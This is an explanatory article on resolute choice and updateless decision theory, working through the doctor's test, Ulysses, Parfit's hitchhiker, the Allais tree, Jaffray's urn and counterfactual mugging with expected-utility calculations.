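# Resolute choice and updateless decision theory

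## Why a plan and a later choice can disagree

Resolute choice and updateless decision theory are two proposals in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and wants. Both concern an agent that makes a plan, recalculates partway through carrying it out, and finds that a different act now looks better. The philosopher Edward McClennen, who set out resolute choice in 1990, held that the agent may rationally continue with the plan it judged best at the start. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, set out updateless decision theory in 2009 on the web forum LessWrong. He proposed that the agent should follow the overall policy that is best when judged from a standpoint before it observed anything.

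Neither proposal usually makes a difference, because for an ordinary agent in an ordinary situation, the plan that looked best at the start still looks best at every later point. This is a theorem with a short proof, and both literatures are about cases where one of its premises is false.

### Trees, plans and expected utility

A doctor has a patient whose infection is equally likely to be bacterial or viral. She will run a test, read the result, and then either prescribe antibiotics or wait. Decision theorists draw this kind of problem as a decision tree, a diagram that forks wherever chance settles something (the test comes back positive or negative) and wherever the agent chooses (antibiotics or waiting), with an outcome at the end of every branch. A plan specifies what the agent will do at each choice she might reach. The doctor has four possible plans: always prescribe, never prescribe,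 prescribe only after a positive result, and prescribe only after a negative one. Writers on resolute choice use the word "plan" for what writers on updateless decision theory call a "policy".

To compare plans, the doctor needs numbers for how good the outcomes are, which decision theorists call utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains where these numbers can come from. Suppose someone likes Cardiff best as a holiday, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and would be just as happy with Bangkok as with a lottery that gives a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam. Then Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 on a scale with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. Only the relative distances between utilities matter, so we can put the zero anywhere. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its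 probability. Under the standard theory, an agent should pick the act with the highest expected utility.

Suppose antibiotics are worth 90 if the infection is bacterial and 60 if it is viral, while waiting is worth 20 if it is bacterial and 90 if it is viral. The test comes back positive for 80% of bacterial infections and 20% of viral ones. When the doctor sees a positive result, she updates by replacing her even odds with the probabilities conditional on what she has observed, which are 80% bacterial and 20% viral. Antibiotics then have an expected utility of 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84, and waiting has 34. After a negative result, the probabilities are reversed, so antibiotics have an expected utility of 66 and waiting has 76.

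She could also have chosen a plan before seeing the result. Each result has a probability of one half, so treating only after a positive result is worth half of 84 plus half of 76, which is 80. Always treating is worth 75, never treating 55, and treating only after a negative result 50. The best of the four plans consists of the same acts she would have chosen if she had waited for the result before deciding.

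### Naive and sophisticated choice

Ulysses is the standard example of someone whose plan and later choice can disagree. His ship must pass the island of the Sirens, whose song makes every sailor who hears it want to stay. Before setting out, he most wants to hear the song untied and then sail home. His second preference is to have the crew tie him to the mast, which gets him home with some humiliation. His last preference is to spend his life on the island.

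A naive agent treats every path through the tree as open to it and starts along the best one. Naive Ulysses therefore sails untied, hears the song, and stays on the island, the outcome he had ranked last. A sophisticated agent first predicts what it will choose at each later point and discards any plan it would not carry out. Sophisticated Ulysses sees that he will not want to go home once he hears the song, so he rejects the plan to sail untied and then go home, and has himself tied up. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, trace this kind of agent to the economist Robert Strotz, who described it in 1955.

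Sophistication saves Ulysses from the island, but by the ranking he held when he set out, he would have done better still if he could have sailed untied and kept to his course. A resolute agent aims for this better outcome by adopting the plan that is best ex ante, meaning as judged before the events in question, and then carrying it out. Whether Ulysses could do this while hearing the song, and whether it would be rational, are harder questions.

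### Parfit's hitchhiker

In the next case, the agent's wants stay the same throughout. The original version comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man's car breaks down in the desert at midnight, and he offers the only other driver a great reward for taking him home. He cannot pay until they arrive, and he cannot lie convincingly because a blush or his tone of voice gives him away. He also knows that he never does what he believes will be worse for himself. Paying once he is home would leave him worse off, so he knows that he would not pay. The driver can see this and refuses, so the man spends the night in the desert.

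Later writers changed the penalty from a cold night to death. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, set the loss from being left to die at 1,000,000 and the promised payment at 1,000, and give the driver 99% accuracy in detecting lies. If we set the value of dying at 0 and of a free rescue at 1,000,000, and assume the driver errs equally often in both directions, she also leaves behind one honest agent in a hundred. The two plans then compare as follows.

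$$V(\text{pay}) = 0.99 \times (1{,}000{,}000 - 1{,}000) + 0.01 \times 0 = 989{,}010$$

$$V(\text{refuse}) = 0.01 \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 0.99 \times 0 = 10{,}000$$

The gap is very large, and with these stakes, planning to pay is the better plan whenever the driver's accuracy exceeds about 50.03%.

After the rescue, the agent is in the city, standing in front of the cash machine. Paying leaves it with 999,000 and walking away leaves it with 1,000,000. If it recalculates at this point, it finds that walking away is better by 1,000.

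Decision theorists have two rival rules for evaluating acts, and this result might seem to depend on which one an agent follows. An agent that follows causal decision theory rates an act by what it would bring about, holding fixed whatever the act cannot influence, such as a prediction that someone has already made. An agent that follows evidential decision theory rates an act by how good the news would be that it had performed it. It uses probabilities conditional on the act, so an act can count as a sign of a welcome state that it does nothing to cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* favors the causal rule, on the ground that a good decision aims at a good outcome and not at evidence of one.

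In the city, the dispute between causal and evidential decision theory makes no difference to the choice. The causal agent refuses to pay because paying cannot cause a rescue that has already happened. The evidential agent also refuses, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out, because it already knows it is in the city, so all it would learn from paying is that it is 1,000 poorer. Both agents evaluate paying after updating on their arrival.

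Parfit argues that the agent cannot simply decide, out in the desert, to keep its word. A man who knows that he never does what is worse for him knows that he will not pay, and "I cannot decide to do what I know that I shall not do." On the theory Parfit is examining, each person's one rational aim is that his own life go as well as possible. The theory implies that this man should make himself trustworthy if he can, but that the payment itself would still be irrational, since he believes that it is worse for him. Parfit sees no contradiction in this, because he thinks it can be rational to give oneself a disposition that leads to irrational acts. Defenders of resolute choice and of updateless decision theory make the stronger claim that the payment itself can be rational.

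Suppose the naive agent sincerely intends to pay, because it has never thought about how things will look in the city, and changes its mind once there. If the driver reads only present intentions, this agent gets its ride 99 times in 100 and keeps the money, for an expected 990,000. That is more than any other agent gets, including the one that pays. The example therefore needs another assumption to rule this out. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that the agents are clever enough to know what they will do on arrival. In Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, an entry in an online reference work, the driver asks whether the agent has really thought through what it will do, and watches its face as it answers. With either addition, the driver in effect responds to a forecast of what the agent will do in the city, so a sincere intention to pay is not enough to get a ride. Decision theorists call such a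 driver a predictor, meaning a part of the agent's surroundings that responds to a forecast of what the agent will do, or of what it would have done.

### When the best plan is also the best choice

The doctor had no such trouble, and the reason is general. Let *o* stand for anything the agent might observe before it chooses, and let π be a plan, so that π(*o*) is the act that π prescribes after *o*. Let *s* stand for the facts the agent remains uncertain about, and *u* for its utilities. The value of the plan from the start is the average of *u* over every combination of observation and fact:

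$$V(\pi) = \sum_{o}\sum_{s} P(o, s)\, u(\pi(o), s)$$

The probability of *o* and *s* together equals the probability of *o* times the probability of *s* given *o*. Substituting that, and collecting the terms that belong to each observation, gives

$$V(\pi) = \sum_{o} P(o)\, EU(\pi(o) \mid o)$$

where the last factor is the expected utility of the prescribed act by the updated probabilities. This is the calculation that gave 80 for the doctor's best plan.

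Each observation contributes one term to the sum, and the plan enters that term only through the act it prescribes there. One can therefore maximise the terms separately. To see that nothing else will do, suppose that π is the best plan and that after some observation *o* with positive probability another act *a* has higher expected utility than π(*o*). Build a new plan that prescribes *a* after *o* and copies π everywhere else. Its value exceeds that of π by

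$$P(o)\,\bigl[EU(a \mid o) - EU(\pi(o) \mid o)\bigr] > 0$$

so π was not the best plan after all. In a tree with several choices in a row, the agent can run the same argument from the last choice back to the first.

Statisticians have long known this result. Lim and Park state it for an agent with a single set of prior probabilities who picks a rule from data to actions: the rule that is best before the data arrive remains optimal after almost any data. They call this property dynamic consistency. They explicitly require that the available rules allow pasting, which means that if two rules are available, so is the rule that follows one of them on some observations and the other on the rest. The proof above used pasting when it changed π at only one point. The result can fail after an observation with probability zero, because such an observation contributes nothing to the sum. The best plan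 may therefore prescribe anything there, including an act the agent would regret.

Where the theorem holds, naive, sophisticated, resolute and updateless agents all make the same choices, except possibly when two acts are equally good. The naive agent sets out on the best plan and, recalculating at each point, finds no reason to leave it. The sophisticated agent predicts its own later choices and finds that they match the best plan, so it has nothing to guard against. The resolute agent keeps to the plan, though it is never tempted to leave it. The updateless agent compares policies using probabilities that it has not conditioned on its observations, and it arrives at the same policy. An observer therefore could not tell the four apart by their behavior in the doctor's case.

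### Four ways the result fails

Preferences can change along the way. The proof uses the same utilities *u* at the start and after the observation, but Ulysses's utilities change. He ranks home above the island when he sets out and reverses that ranking once he hears the song.

The agent may also value gambles in a way that is not a sum over branches. For example, it may have a range of probability distributions and judge each plan by its worst expected result across the range. Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, observe that the earlier and later optimum can conflict with a set of distributions but not with a single one. They discuss a fair coin that is tossed twice, where the second toss may depend on the first in any way. Suppose the agent is offered a bet that wins 10 if the second toss is heads and loses 8 if it is tails. The second toss has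 an overall probability of one half of landing heads, so the plan to take the bet whatever the first toss shows is worth 1 under every distribution in the range. But once the agent sees the first toss, whether heads or tails, the second toss could be certain to be tails for all it knows. The worst case is then a loss of 8, so it declines. The dependence that is worst after one result is best after the other, but an agent that takes the worst case of each branch separately does not count the gain in one branch against the loss in the other.

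A predictor can make what happens in one branch depend on what the agent would do in another. In the hitchhiker case, the agent observes either the city or the empty road. The formula treats the probability of each as fixed, but these probabilities depend on whether the agent would pay in the city. Switching from paying to refusing raises the expected utility in the city from 999,000 to 1,000,000, but cuts the probability of reaching the city from 0.99 to 0.01. The agent at the cash machine recalculates only the expected utility. In other cases, the probabilities are fixed but the payoffs depend on what the agent would do. In counterfactual mugging, a predictor asks an agent that has lost a coin toss for money. Had the toss gone the other way, the predictor would have rewarded the agent if it was the sort that pays.

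Finally, the agent may be unable to tell two of its choice points apart. Suppose a forgetful motorist needs to drive past one exit and take the next, but the two look identical to him. He cannot plan to do different things at them, so any change to his plan for one exit also changes his plan for the other.

Resolute choice grew out of problems with changing preferences and with gambles that agents do not value branch by branch, and the gambles shaped the debate most. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory, defenders of resolute choice such as McClennen and the economist Mark Machina typically also defend preferences that violate the independence axiom, which requires that an agent who prefers A to B also prefer a chance of A to the same chance of B, whatever fills the remaining probability. According to the entry, resolute choice does not help Ulysses,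 because his change of attitude is inexplicable. Updateless decision theory grew out of problems involving predictors and choice points that the agent cannot tell apart, and its proponents have mostly kept expected utility unchanged.

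## Resolute choice as McClennen defined it

Resolute choice began as a reply to an argument for expected utility. In the late 1980s, the economist Peter Hammond argued that in some decision trees, agents who value gambles in other ways will start on one plan and switch to another, and can end up worse off by their own standards. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, McClennen (1990) set out several plausible principles of choice over time that together yield Hammond's conclusion, and asked whether a rational agent must accept them all. The conflict between the principles is easiest to see in a pair of choices that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953.

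### The Allais case in two steps

Allais posed two choices. The first is between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between a 10% chance of $5 million and an 11% chance of $1 million, with nothing otherwise. People most commonly take the certain million in the first choice and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second. An agent that maximizes expected utility cannot do both. If getting nothing has zero utility, the first answer requires that 0.11 times the utility of $1 million exceed 0.10 times the utility of $5 million, and the second requires the reverse.

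Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, describes how economists turned the second choice into a decision tree. The agent gets nothing with probability 0.89, and with probability 0.11 it reaches a choice between $1 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of $5 million.

At the start, the plan to gamble gives a 0.11 × 10/11 = 0.10 chance of $5 million, while the plan to take the million gives a 0.11 chance of $1 million. These are the options in Allais's second choice, so an agent with the common preferences plans to gamble. But if it also prefers a certain million to a gamble with a 1/11 chance of leaving it with nothing, it will want the million if it reaches the choice.

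The naive agent plans to gamble, but changes its mind on arrival and takes the million. The sophisticated agent foresees that it would change its mind, so it plans from the start to take the million. The resolute agent plans to gamble and does so.

The conflict depends on the extra assumption about what the agent wants on arrival, which does not follow from Allais's two choices. An agent that would rather gamble on arrival avoids the conflict in the first tree but faces one in a second tree, which is identical except that the 0.89 branch pays $1 million. There, the agent's options from the start are those of Allais's first choice, so it plans to take the million, but on arrival it wants to gamble.

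In the original tree, the naive and sophisticated agents end up with the same money. To tell them apart, McClennen used a slightly larger tree, with sums that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had used in 1979. The agent can first enter a lottery that gives it a 34% chance of reaching a choice between $2,400 for certain and a 33/34 chance of $2,500. If it declines, it has a 34% chance of getting $2,401 and otherwise gets $1. At the start, the agent likes a 33% chance of $2,500 best, but if it reached the choice it would prefer the certain $2,400. The naive agent enters, planning to gamble, and then takes the $2,400 if it gets the chance. Declining would have given it a dollar more whether it won or lost the lottery. The sophisticated agent declines, and the resolute agent enters and gambles.

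### The principles and the one that resolute choice gives up

McClennen's principles concern which plans an agent finds acceptable. Simple reduction applies when the agent makes a single choice at the outset and chance determines everything afterward. Under this principle, the agent accepts a plan if and only if it accepts the gamble that the plan yields. An agent that satisfies the principle cares about the possible outcomes and their probabilities, not about how the decision tree arranges them.

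The next principle is normal-form/extensive-form coincidence. It requires the agent to accept the same plans whether a machine would carry them out from start to finish or the agent must make each choice when the time comes. Together with simple reduction, this gives what McClennen called plan reduction, under which the agent judges every plan by the gamble it yields, however many choices the plan involves.

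To state the last two principles, let *S* be the set of available plans, *D*(*S*) the plans the agent accepts at the start, and *n* a later choice point. The agent could assess its options at *n* in three ways.

- *D*(*S*)(*n*) contains whatever remains to be done at *n* under the plans it accepted at the start.
- *D*(*S*(*n*)) contains the options it accepts when it is actually at *n*.
- *D*(*S*(*n*)ᵈ) contains the options it would accept if *n* were the beginning of a new problem, with no earlier choices and no other branches.

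Dynamic consistency requires the sets on the first two lines to match wherever an accepted plan can still be carried out. Separability requires the sets on the last two lines to match. So an agent that satisfies both principles has

$$D(S)(n) = D(S(n)) = D(S(n)^d)$$

This cannot hold in the Allais tree. Plan reduction implies that, at the start, the agent accepts only the plan to gamble, so the set on the left contains only the gamble. The agent would choose the million in a new problem, so the set on the right contains only the million. An agent with these preferences must therefore give up one of the principles, and each of the three agents gives up a different one.

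| Agent | Plan at the start | Choice on arrival | Principle given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Gamble | Million | Dynamic consistency |
| Sophisticated | Million | Million | Normal-form/extensive-form coincidence |
| Resolute | Gamble | Gamble | Separability |

The sophisticated agent would press the button for the gamble if it had the machine, but it rejects the same plan when it must make the later choice itself. The resolute agent treats the two situations alike. The drawback is that when it reaches the later choice, it chooses differently from how it would if someone offered it the same two options on their own. It still considers the 0.89 chance of getting nothing, even though it now knows that this branch did not occur.

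McClennen defended giving up separability on pragmatic grounds. According to Lotito, he held that a principle is a requirement of rationality only if agents who violate it pursue their goals less effectively than they could have.

### Does the resolute agent want to gamble?

We can interpret the resolute agent as wanting to gamble when it reaches the choice, because its preferences now follow the plan, or as still preferring the million and gambling anyway.

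Lotito uses both descriptions. In her prose, the agent acts on its resolve even when the plan requires a choice that it "disprefers". In her formal appendix, the agent first works out which plans are acceptable at the start, and what it accepts at *n* has to agree with them. On that definition, the gamble is the only option it finds acceptable when it reaches *n*. This fits a phrase she quotes from McClennen, that the resolute agent takes its first assessment of the plans to be "dispositive" of any later one, meaning that it settles the matter. We can partly reconcile the two descriptions by saying that the agent disprefers the gamble in the sense that it would have rejected it in a new problem, although it accepts it in this tree.

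Machina gave the changed preference a mathematical form. His agent applies its original preferences to the whole gamble, including the branches that did not occur. When it reaches the later choice, it compares "an 0.89 chance of nothing and an 0.11 chance of the gamble" with "an 0.89 chance of nothing and an 0.11 chance of the million". These are the same options it compared at the start, so it ranks them in the same order. Machina thought that a risk the agent has already run still matters to it, even if the bad outcome did not happen. Lotito regards Machina's model as substantially equivalent to McClennen's.

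The philosopher David Gauthier defended acting on a plan without any such change in what the agent wants. In his example, a farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbor's a week later, and each will do better if they harvest together. The neighbor will help only if she expects help in return, and she is a good judge of sincerity. But the farmer is about to retire to Florida and does not care about her, so once she has helped him, the rest of his life will go better if he does not help her. He knows this, and his aim throughout is that his life go as well as possible. Gauthier (1994) argued in *Assure and Threaten* that it is nevertheless rational for him to help.

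Gauthier argues that we should judge a way of deliberating by everything it does for the agent's aim, including the acts it makes possible. If the farmer always asked what would be best from now on, he could not make a sincere promise, like Parfit's hitchhiker, and he would harvest alone. A way of deliberating that leads him to keep his word lets him make the promise, and so serves his aim better. For Gauthier, an act is rational if a rational way of deliberating selects it. Parfit had allowed that it could be rational for such a man to make himself irrational. Gauthier replied that we need not call the man irrational, since there is an account of rational deliberation that is not self-defeating in this case.

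We cannot tell the two kinds of resolute agent apart by their choices, since both gamble in the Allais case, but they face different challenges. If the agent's preferences follow the plan, it never acts against them, but one can ask why a branch that can no longer be reached should affect what it wants. If its preferences do not change, one can ask how it can be rational to choose what it likes less, and a standard objection to resolute choice is based on this question.

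### Cooperation between earlier and later selves

McClennen also had to explain why anyone would carry out such a plan. He treated the agent as a series of selves, each choosing at its own time and with its own preferences. Sophisticated choice then resembles a game among strangers, in which each self predicts what the later ones will do and chooses accordingly, whereas in resolute choice the selves cooperate. Lotito reports in *Resolute Choice in interaction* that McClennen attached a condition to this cooperation, which he called intrapersonal optimality. It requires that both the earlier and the later self do better under the resolute plan than they would without resoluteness. She calls this at least a partial answer to the question of when people can be resolute.

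The Allais case does not meet the condition if the later self keeps the preference it would have in a new problem. Without resoluteness, the later self would take the million, which it prefers. Only the earlier self gains from the gamble. In McClennen's larger tree, the later self would also have been happier if the agent had declined the lottery, since it would now have $2,401 for certain. These trees show how resolute choice differs from its rivals, but they are poor examples of a bargain that both selves would want to keep.

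Jaffray (1998), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, gives an example in which both selves do gain. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. The agent dislikes betting on unknown odds. It values a $100 bet on red at $33.33, but a $100 bet on black, or on yellow, at somewhat less, say $25. Someone will toss a fair coin and then draw a ball. With Jaffray's small bonus set at $1, the agent has these options:

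- If it enters the game, it chooses a bet after the coin toss. It can take $100 if the ball is red, or it can take $2 plus a $100 bet on black after heads or on yellow after tails.
- If it stays out, it gets $1, plus $100 if the result is heads and black or tails and yellow.

Before the toss, the chance of "heads and black or tails and yellow" is exactly one third, whatever the mix of balls. So the plan to enter and bet on black after heads and yellow after tails is worth $35.33. Staying out is worth $34.33, and entering to bet on red is worth $33.33. But once the coin has landed heads, the bet on red is worth $33.33 and the bet on black, including its $2, is worth only $27. The sophisticated agent foresees that it would switch to red, so it stays out. It gives up a plan that would have paid it a dollar more whichever way the coin landed and whichever ball was drawn.

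The resolute agent enters and, after heads, bets on black, though its later self would still rather bet on red. If it were an agent that switches, and knew this about itself, it would have stayed out and would now hold $1 plus the bet on black, a total it values at $26. By keeping to the plan it has $27. The earlier self also gains a dollar, so both selves have a reason to cooperate.

Jaffray asks why the selves should cooperate even then, since the later one could do better still by switching. He suggests that they are helped by sharing many interests and being unable to hide their intentions from one another. According to the Adrian Piper Research Archive Foundation's *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, McClennen argued in 1997 that people should be able to defend a plan both when they make it and when they act on it, because planning saves resources they value at both times. *McClennen on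 Resolute Choice* goes further and argues that resolute choice can be justified even when neither self benefits. On this view, which it presents as Kantian, being resolute means that reason keeps one's ranking of the options consistent over time, and it does not take willpower.

Describing resolute choice as bargaining between an earlier and a later self fits best if the later self has preferences of its own. If adopting the plan has already changed what the later self wants, the two selves have no conflict to bargain over.

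### Gauthier's test

Gauthier thought it could be rational to break a foolish promise, even one made sincerely. Suppose someone promises to meet a friend tomorrow, come what may, having forgotten that he needs the time to prepare for an important interview. If missing the meeting would only slightly inconvenience the friend, Gauthier thought it was clearly rational to break the promise.

He considered requiring people to keep only promises that were rational to make, but this lets them off too easily. Suppose I offer you $100 for something when I should have known you would sell it for $50. My offer was not rational, so under this rule I could take the object and refuse to pay. If you knew I thought this way, you would be unwise to trade with me.

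Gauthier therefore proposed that, when the time comes to act, the agent should instead ask whether keeping its word will leave it better off than if it had given no assurance. If so, keeping its word is rational, even if a better offer was possible. The promise to meet fails this test, while the $100 offer passes if the object is worth more than $100 to the buyer. Parfit's hitchhiker passes easily, since paying leaves him with 999,000, and he would have had nothing if he had been unable to promise and had died in the desert.

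The test marks a change in Gauthier's views. Parfit (2001) describes someone who becomes disposed to ignore threats because he reasonably expects this to stop another person from enslaving him by threatening to set off a bomb. In a momentary lapse, the other person threatens to blow them both up unless he gives her a coconut. Gauthier had once accepted that it would be rational to ignore the threat, even knowing that she would carry it out. On his later view, as Parfit states it, acting on a disposition is rational if we have reason to believe that acquiring it made our lives go better. The man in the example has no such reason, because he will die if he ignores the threat.

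The agent applies Gauthier's test when it is about to act, so the test can reject a plan that was a good bet but turned out badly. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that has lost the coin toss would be richer if it had never committed to paying, so the test does not support paying. McClennen's condition of mutual gain gives the same result if we count the self that lost the toss and judge its gains by its actual outcome. A resolute agent that simply carries out the plan it judged best at the start would still pay.

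### How much the definition leaves open

Resolute choice leaves open which plan is best. In McClennen's definition, as Lotito presents it, *D*(*S*) contains the plans that the agent finds acceptable "by whatever criteria". The only further requirement is that at least one plan should not rank below the others. An agent can be resolute whether it maximizes expected utility or values gambles in some other way, although an agent that maximizes expected utility will have no conflict to resolve where the theorem about best plans holds.

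The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility is one such alternative. Her theory lets a cautious agent give extra weight to a gamble's worse outcomes. For a gamble with two possible outcomes, the agent starts with the utility of the worse one and adds the difference in utility multiplied by *r*(*p*), where *p* is the probability of the better outcome and *r* expresses the agent's attitude to risk. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak discusses an agent called Rhoda for whom *r*(*p*) = *p*². Suppose Rhoda assigns a utility of 0 to receiving nothing, 1 to receiving $1 million, and 2 to receiving $5 million.

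When Rhoda faces the two options on their own, the gamble is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, and the million is worth 1. In the tree where the other branch pays nothing, her plan to gamble is worth 0.10² × 2 = 0.02 and her plan to take the million is worth 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121. She plans to gamble, and on arrival she still wants to. In the tree where the other branch pays $1 million, taking the million is worth 1 and the plan to gamble is worth

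$$0.99^2 \times 1 + 0.10^2 \times (2 - 1) = 0.9901$$

so she plans to take the million. If she is resolute, she takes it, even though the choice in front of her is the same one in which she would otherwise gamble. Her utilities and her attitude to risk determine the plan, and resoluteness only makes her follow it.

The definition also leaves open whose preferences should determine the plan. In Buchak's description, a resolute agent picks a strategy and sticks to it, but the strategy may reflect its earliest preferences or a compromise among its preferences at different times. Jaffray similarly treats the "dictatorship of the initial Self" as only one form of cooperation. In a weaker form, each self refuses an act only if every plan containing it is dominated, meaning that some other plan does at least as well in every case and better in some. Jaffray constructs an example in which every self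 keeps to this commitment and the agent still ends up with a dominated plan.

Resolute choice also does not require any particular beliefs, or even beliefs that a single set of probabilities could express. The agent in Jaffray's urn example values a bet on red at $33.33 and bets on black and on yellow at $25 each, although it knows that two thirds of the balls are black or yellow. No single assignment of probabilities could produce all three values, yet the agent can still choose the plan it judges best and carry it out.

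## Updateless decision theory as policy selection

Unlike resolute choice, updateless decision theory (UDT) specifies how the agent ranks its plans. The agent ranks them by expected utility, calculated without updating on what it has observed. A case that Vladimir Nesov posted on LessWrong in March 2009, a few months before Dai set out the theory, shows how demanding UDT can be.

### Counterfactual mugging

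In Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), Omega, an honest and very reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin and tells an agent that it landed tails. Omega then asks the agent for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would pay after tails. The agent will never meet Omega again, and nothing else depends on the agent's answer.

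Judged from before the toss, the two policies compare as follows.

$$V(\text{pay}) = 0.5 \times (-100) + 0.5 \times 10{,}000 = 4{,}950$$

$$V(\text{refuse}) = 0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0$$

Once the agent has seen tails and updated, the heads branch has probability zero, so paying is worth −100 and refusing is worth 0. Causal and evidential decision theorists therefore refuse, but a UDT agent pays.

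Omega does not have to predict perfectly for this to hold. If it predicts correctly with probability *p*, whether the agent is disposed to pay or to refuse, the policy of paying is worth 5,000*p* − 50 and refusing is worth 5,000(1 − *p*). Paying is better whenever *p* exceeds 0.505.

By the time Parfit's hitchhiker reaches the cash machine, his disposition to pay has already saved his life, whereas the agent that Omega asks for money has gained nothing from its disposition and never will. Nesov stipulates that the coin lands the same way in practically every branch of a quantum multiverse, so the agent cannot take comfort in another version of itself collecting the $10,000. He also rules out committing in advance. An agent that knew about the offer beforehand could sign a contract to lose $1,000 if it refused to pay, but this agent hears of the offer only after the toss, so even a resolute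 agent has no earlier plan to keep.

The value of paying depends on which other beings the agent thought it might meet. One commenter on Nesov's post imagined a second being, "No-mega", which asks for nothing and gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose the agent's prior probability of meeting No-mega is *q*, and it otherwise meets Omega. Paying is then worth 4,950(1 − *q*) and refusing is worth 10,000*q*, so the agent should refuse if *q* is above about 0.33. With such a prior, it should refuse even when it is plainly facing Omega.

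### Dai's proposal

Yudkowsky had talked about a "timeless decision theory" but had not published it, so Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, built an alternative from the forum's ideas and some of his own. He had come to it partly through doubts about the independence axiom. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*, the post appeared on August 13 and did not yet use the name "updateless decision theory".

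Dai asks the reader to take the place of an AI's decision algorithm, *S*. The algorithm has access to its own source code, receives an input *X*, which is a string containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output *Y*. Dai then asks what difference it makes if *S* returns one output rather than another.

The most direct consequence is that any program that runs *S* on *X* will receive *Y*. There are also logical consequences. For example, a program that instead runs a separately written subroutine on *X* will also receive *Y* if that subroutine always gives the same answers as *S*. Dai then treats the physical world as a program that contains *S*, possibly in several places. *Another attempt to explain UDT*, a later forum post, sums up this outlook as "You're all your copies at once." In counterfactual mugging, *S* appears in both the agent and Omega's prediction.

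The agent starts with a list of programs, any of which might be the real world, and a utility function over their execution histories, which are complete records of how the programs run. For each possible output, a "mathematical intuition" subroutine estimates how likely each combination of histories would be if *S* returned that output on *X*. Dai leaves open how this subroutine works. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the resulting expected utility as

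$$EU_X(Y) = \sum_{E} M(X, Y, E)\, U(E)$$

where *E* is a combination of histories, *U*(*E*) is its utility and *M*(*X*, *Y*, *E*) is the probability that the mathematical intuition gives it. The algorithm returns the output with the highest total.

The agent does not set a world's probability to zero when its input rules that world out. It can ignore a world that never runs *S* on *X* and in which nothing depends on what *S* would return, because such a world adds the same amount to the total for every *Y*. In the heads world of counterfactual mugging, nobody asks the agent for money, but that world contains a prediction of how the agent would respond, so it stays in the calculation.

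Dai models this case as a short program in which the agent starts with $100. He swaps heads and tails. Using Nesov's labels, an agent that pays ends up with nothing after tails and $10,100 after heads, for an average of $5,050. An agent that refuses has $100 either way, so the difference is again $4,950.

### The 2010 correction

The 2009 algorithm chooses the best output for the input it has received. Dai later explained that he had assumed this would also produce the best overall policy. *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy*, which he published in February 2010, describes a case where it might not.

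The case has two copies of an agent, numbered 1 and 2, that run the same algorithm. Each knows its own number and must choose A or B without talking to the other. If they choose differently, each gets $10, and otherwise they get nothing. Copy 1 asks what would happen if the algorithm returned A on the input "1". This depends on what the algorithm returns on the input "2", which copy 1 is not choosing. If copy 1 has no idea what that will be, A and B look equally good to it. Copy 2 is in the same position, and because they share an algorithm, they may well break the tie the same way and get nothing.

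In another example, from the LessWrong wiki, someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers it a choice of $10 or $20. The person also simulates what the agent would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two choices differ. Suppose the agent assigns probability *q* to having chosen $10 in the other case, and thinks its present choice has no bearing on this. Then choosing $10 is worth 10*q* and choosing $20 is worth 20(1 − *q*), so it chooses $10 whenever *q* exceeds two thirds. If it reasons the same way after either result, it chooses $10 in both cases, so its expectation is correct and it never finds out that it could have had $20.

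*UDT1.01*, the first post in a series on making the theory computable, compares this to a game among the versions of the agent in different situations. They all want the same thing, but they can still settle on an outcome that is worse for all of them. This can happen when the outcome is a Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing only its own move. For example, if both versions choose $10, either would get nothing if it alone switched to $20.

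Dai corrected this by having the agent choose its whole policy at once. In the two-copy case, the policy "A on 1, B on 2" earns $20 in total, and so does "B on 1, A on 2". Both copies search over policies in the same way and break ties by the same rule, so they choose the same policy and each carries out its part. Dai called the corrected version UDT1.1 and the original UDT1.

When the agent knows how each possible world would unfold under each policy, we can write UDT1.1 as

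$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{w} P(w)\, U\bigl(h(w, \pi)\bigr)$$

Here *w* is a possible world, *P*(*w*) is its prior probability, and *h*(*w*, π) is the complete history of that world if the agent follows policy π. The agent values a policy by multiplying the prior probability of each world by the utility of its history under that policy, and adding up the results. It picks the policy with the highest sum, π\*, and does π\*(*o*) on observing *o*. The agent uses the observation to look up its action in the policy, but does not update the probabilities in the sum.

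In McAllister's more general version, the agent may be unsure how a world would unfold, and its utility may depend on several worlds together. Dai treats both the probabilities and the utilities as part of the description of what the agent wants, which stays fixed whatever the agent observes.

The formula resembles the one for the doctor's plans, but here each world's history depends on the whole policy, so the agent cannot maximize the sum one observation at a time. The two formulas agree if each world's history depends only on the agent's response to what it observes in that world.

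Dai includes an example of this kind to show that an agent that never explicitly updates can still learn. An urn holds five red and five white balls. Someone draws them one by one, and before each draw the agent states a probability that the ball will be red. The more probability it gave to the color drawn, the better its score. A policy assigns a prediction to every possible sequence of earlier draws. The best policy is to state the proportion of red among the remaining balls, as an agent that updated would. That is 5/10 at the start, 4/9 after one red ball, and 3/8 after two.

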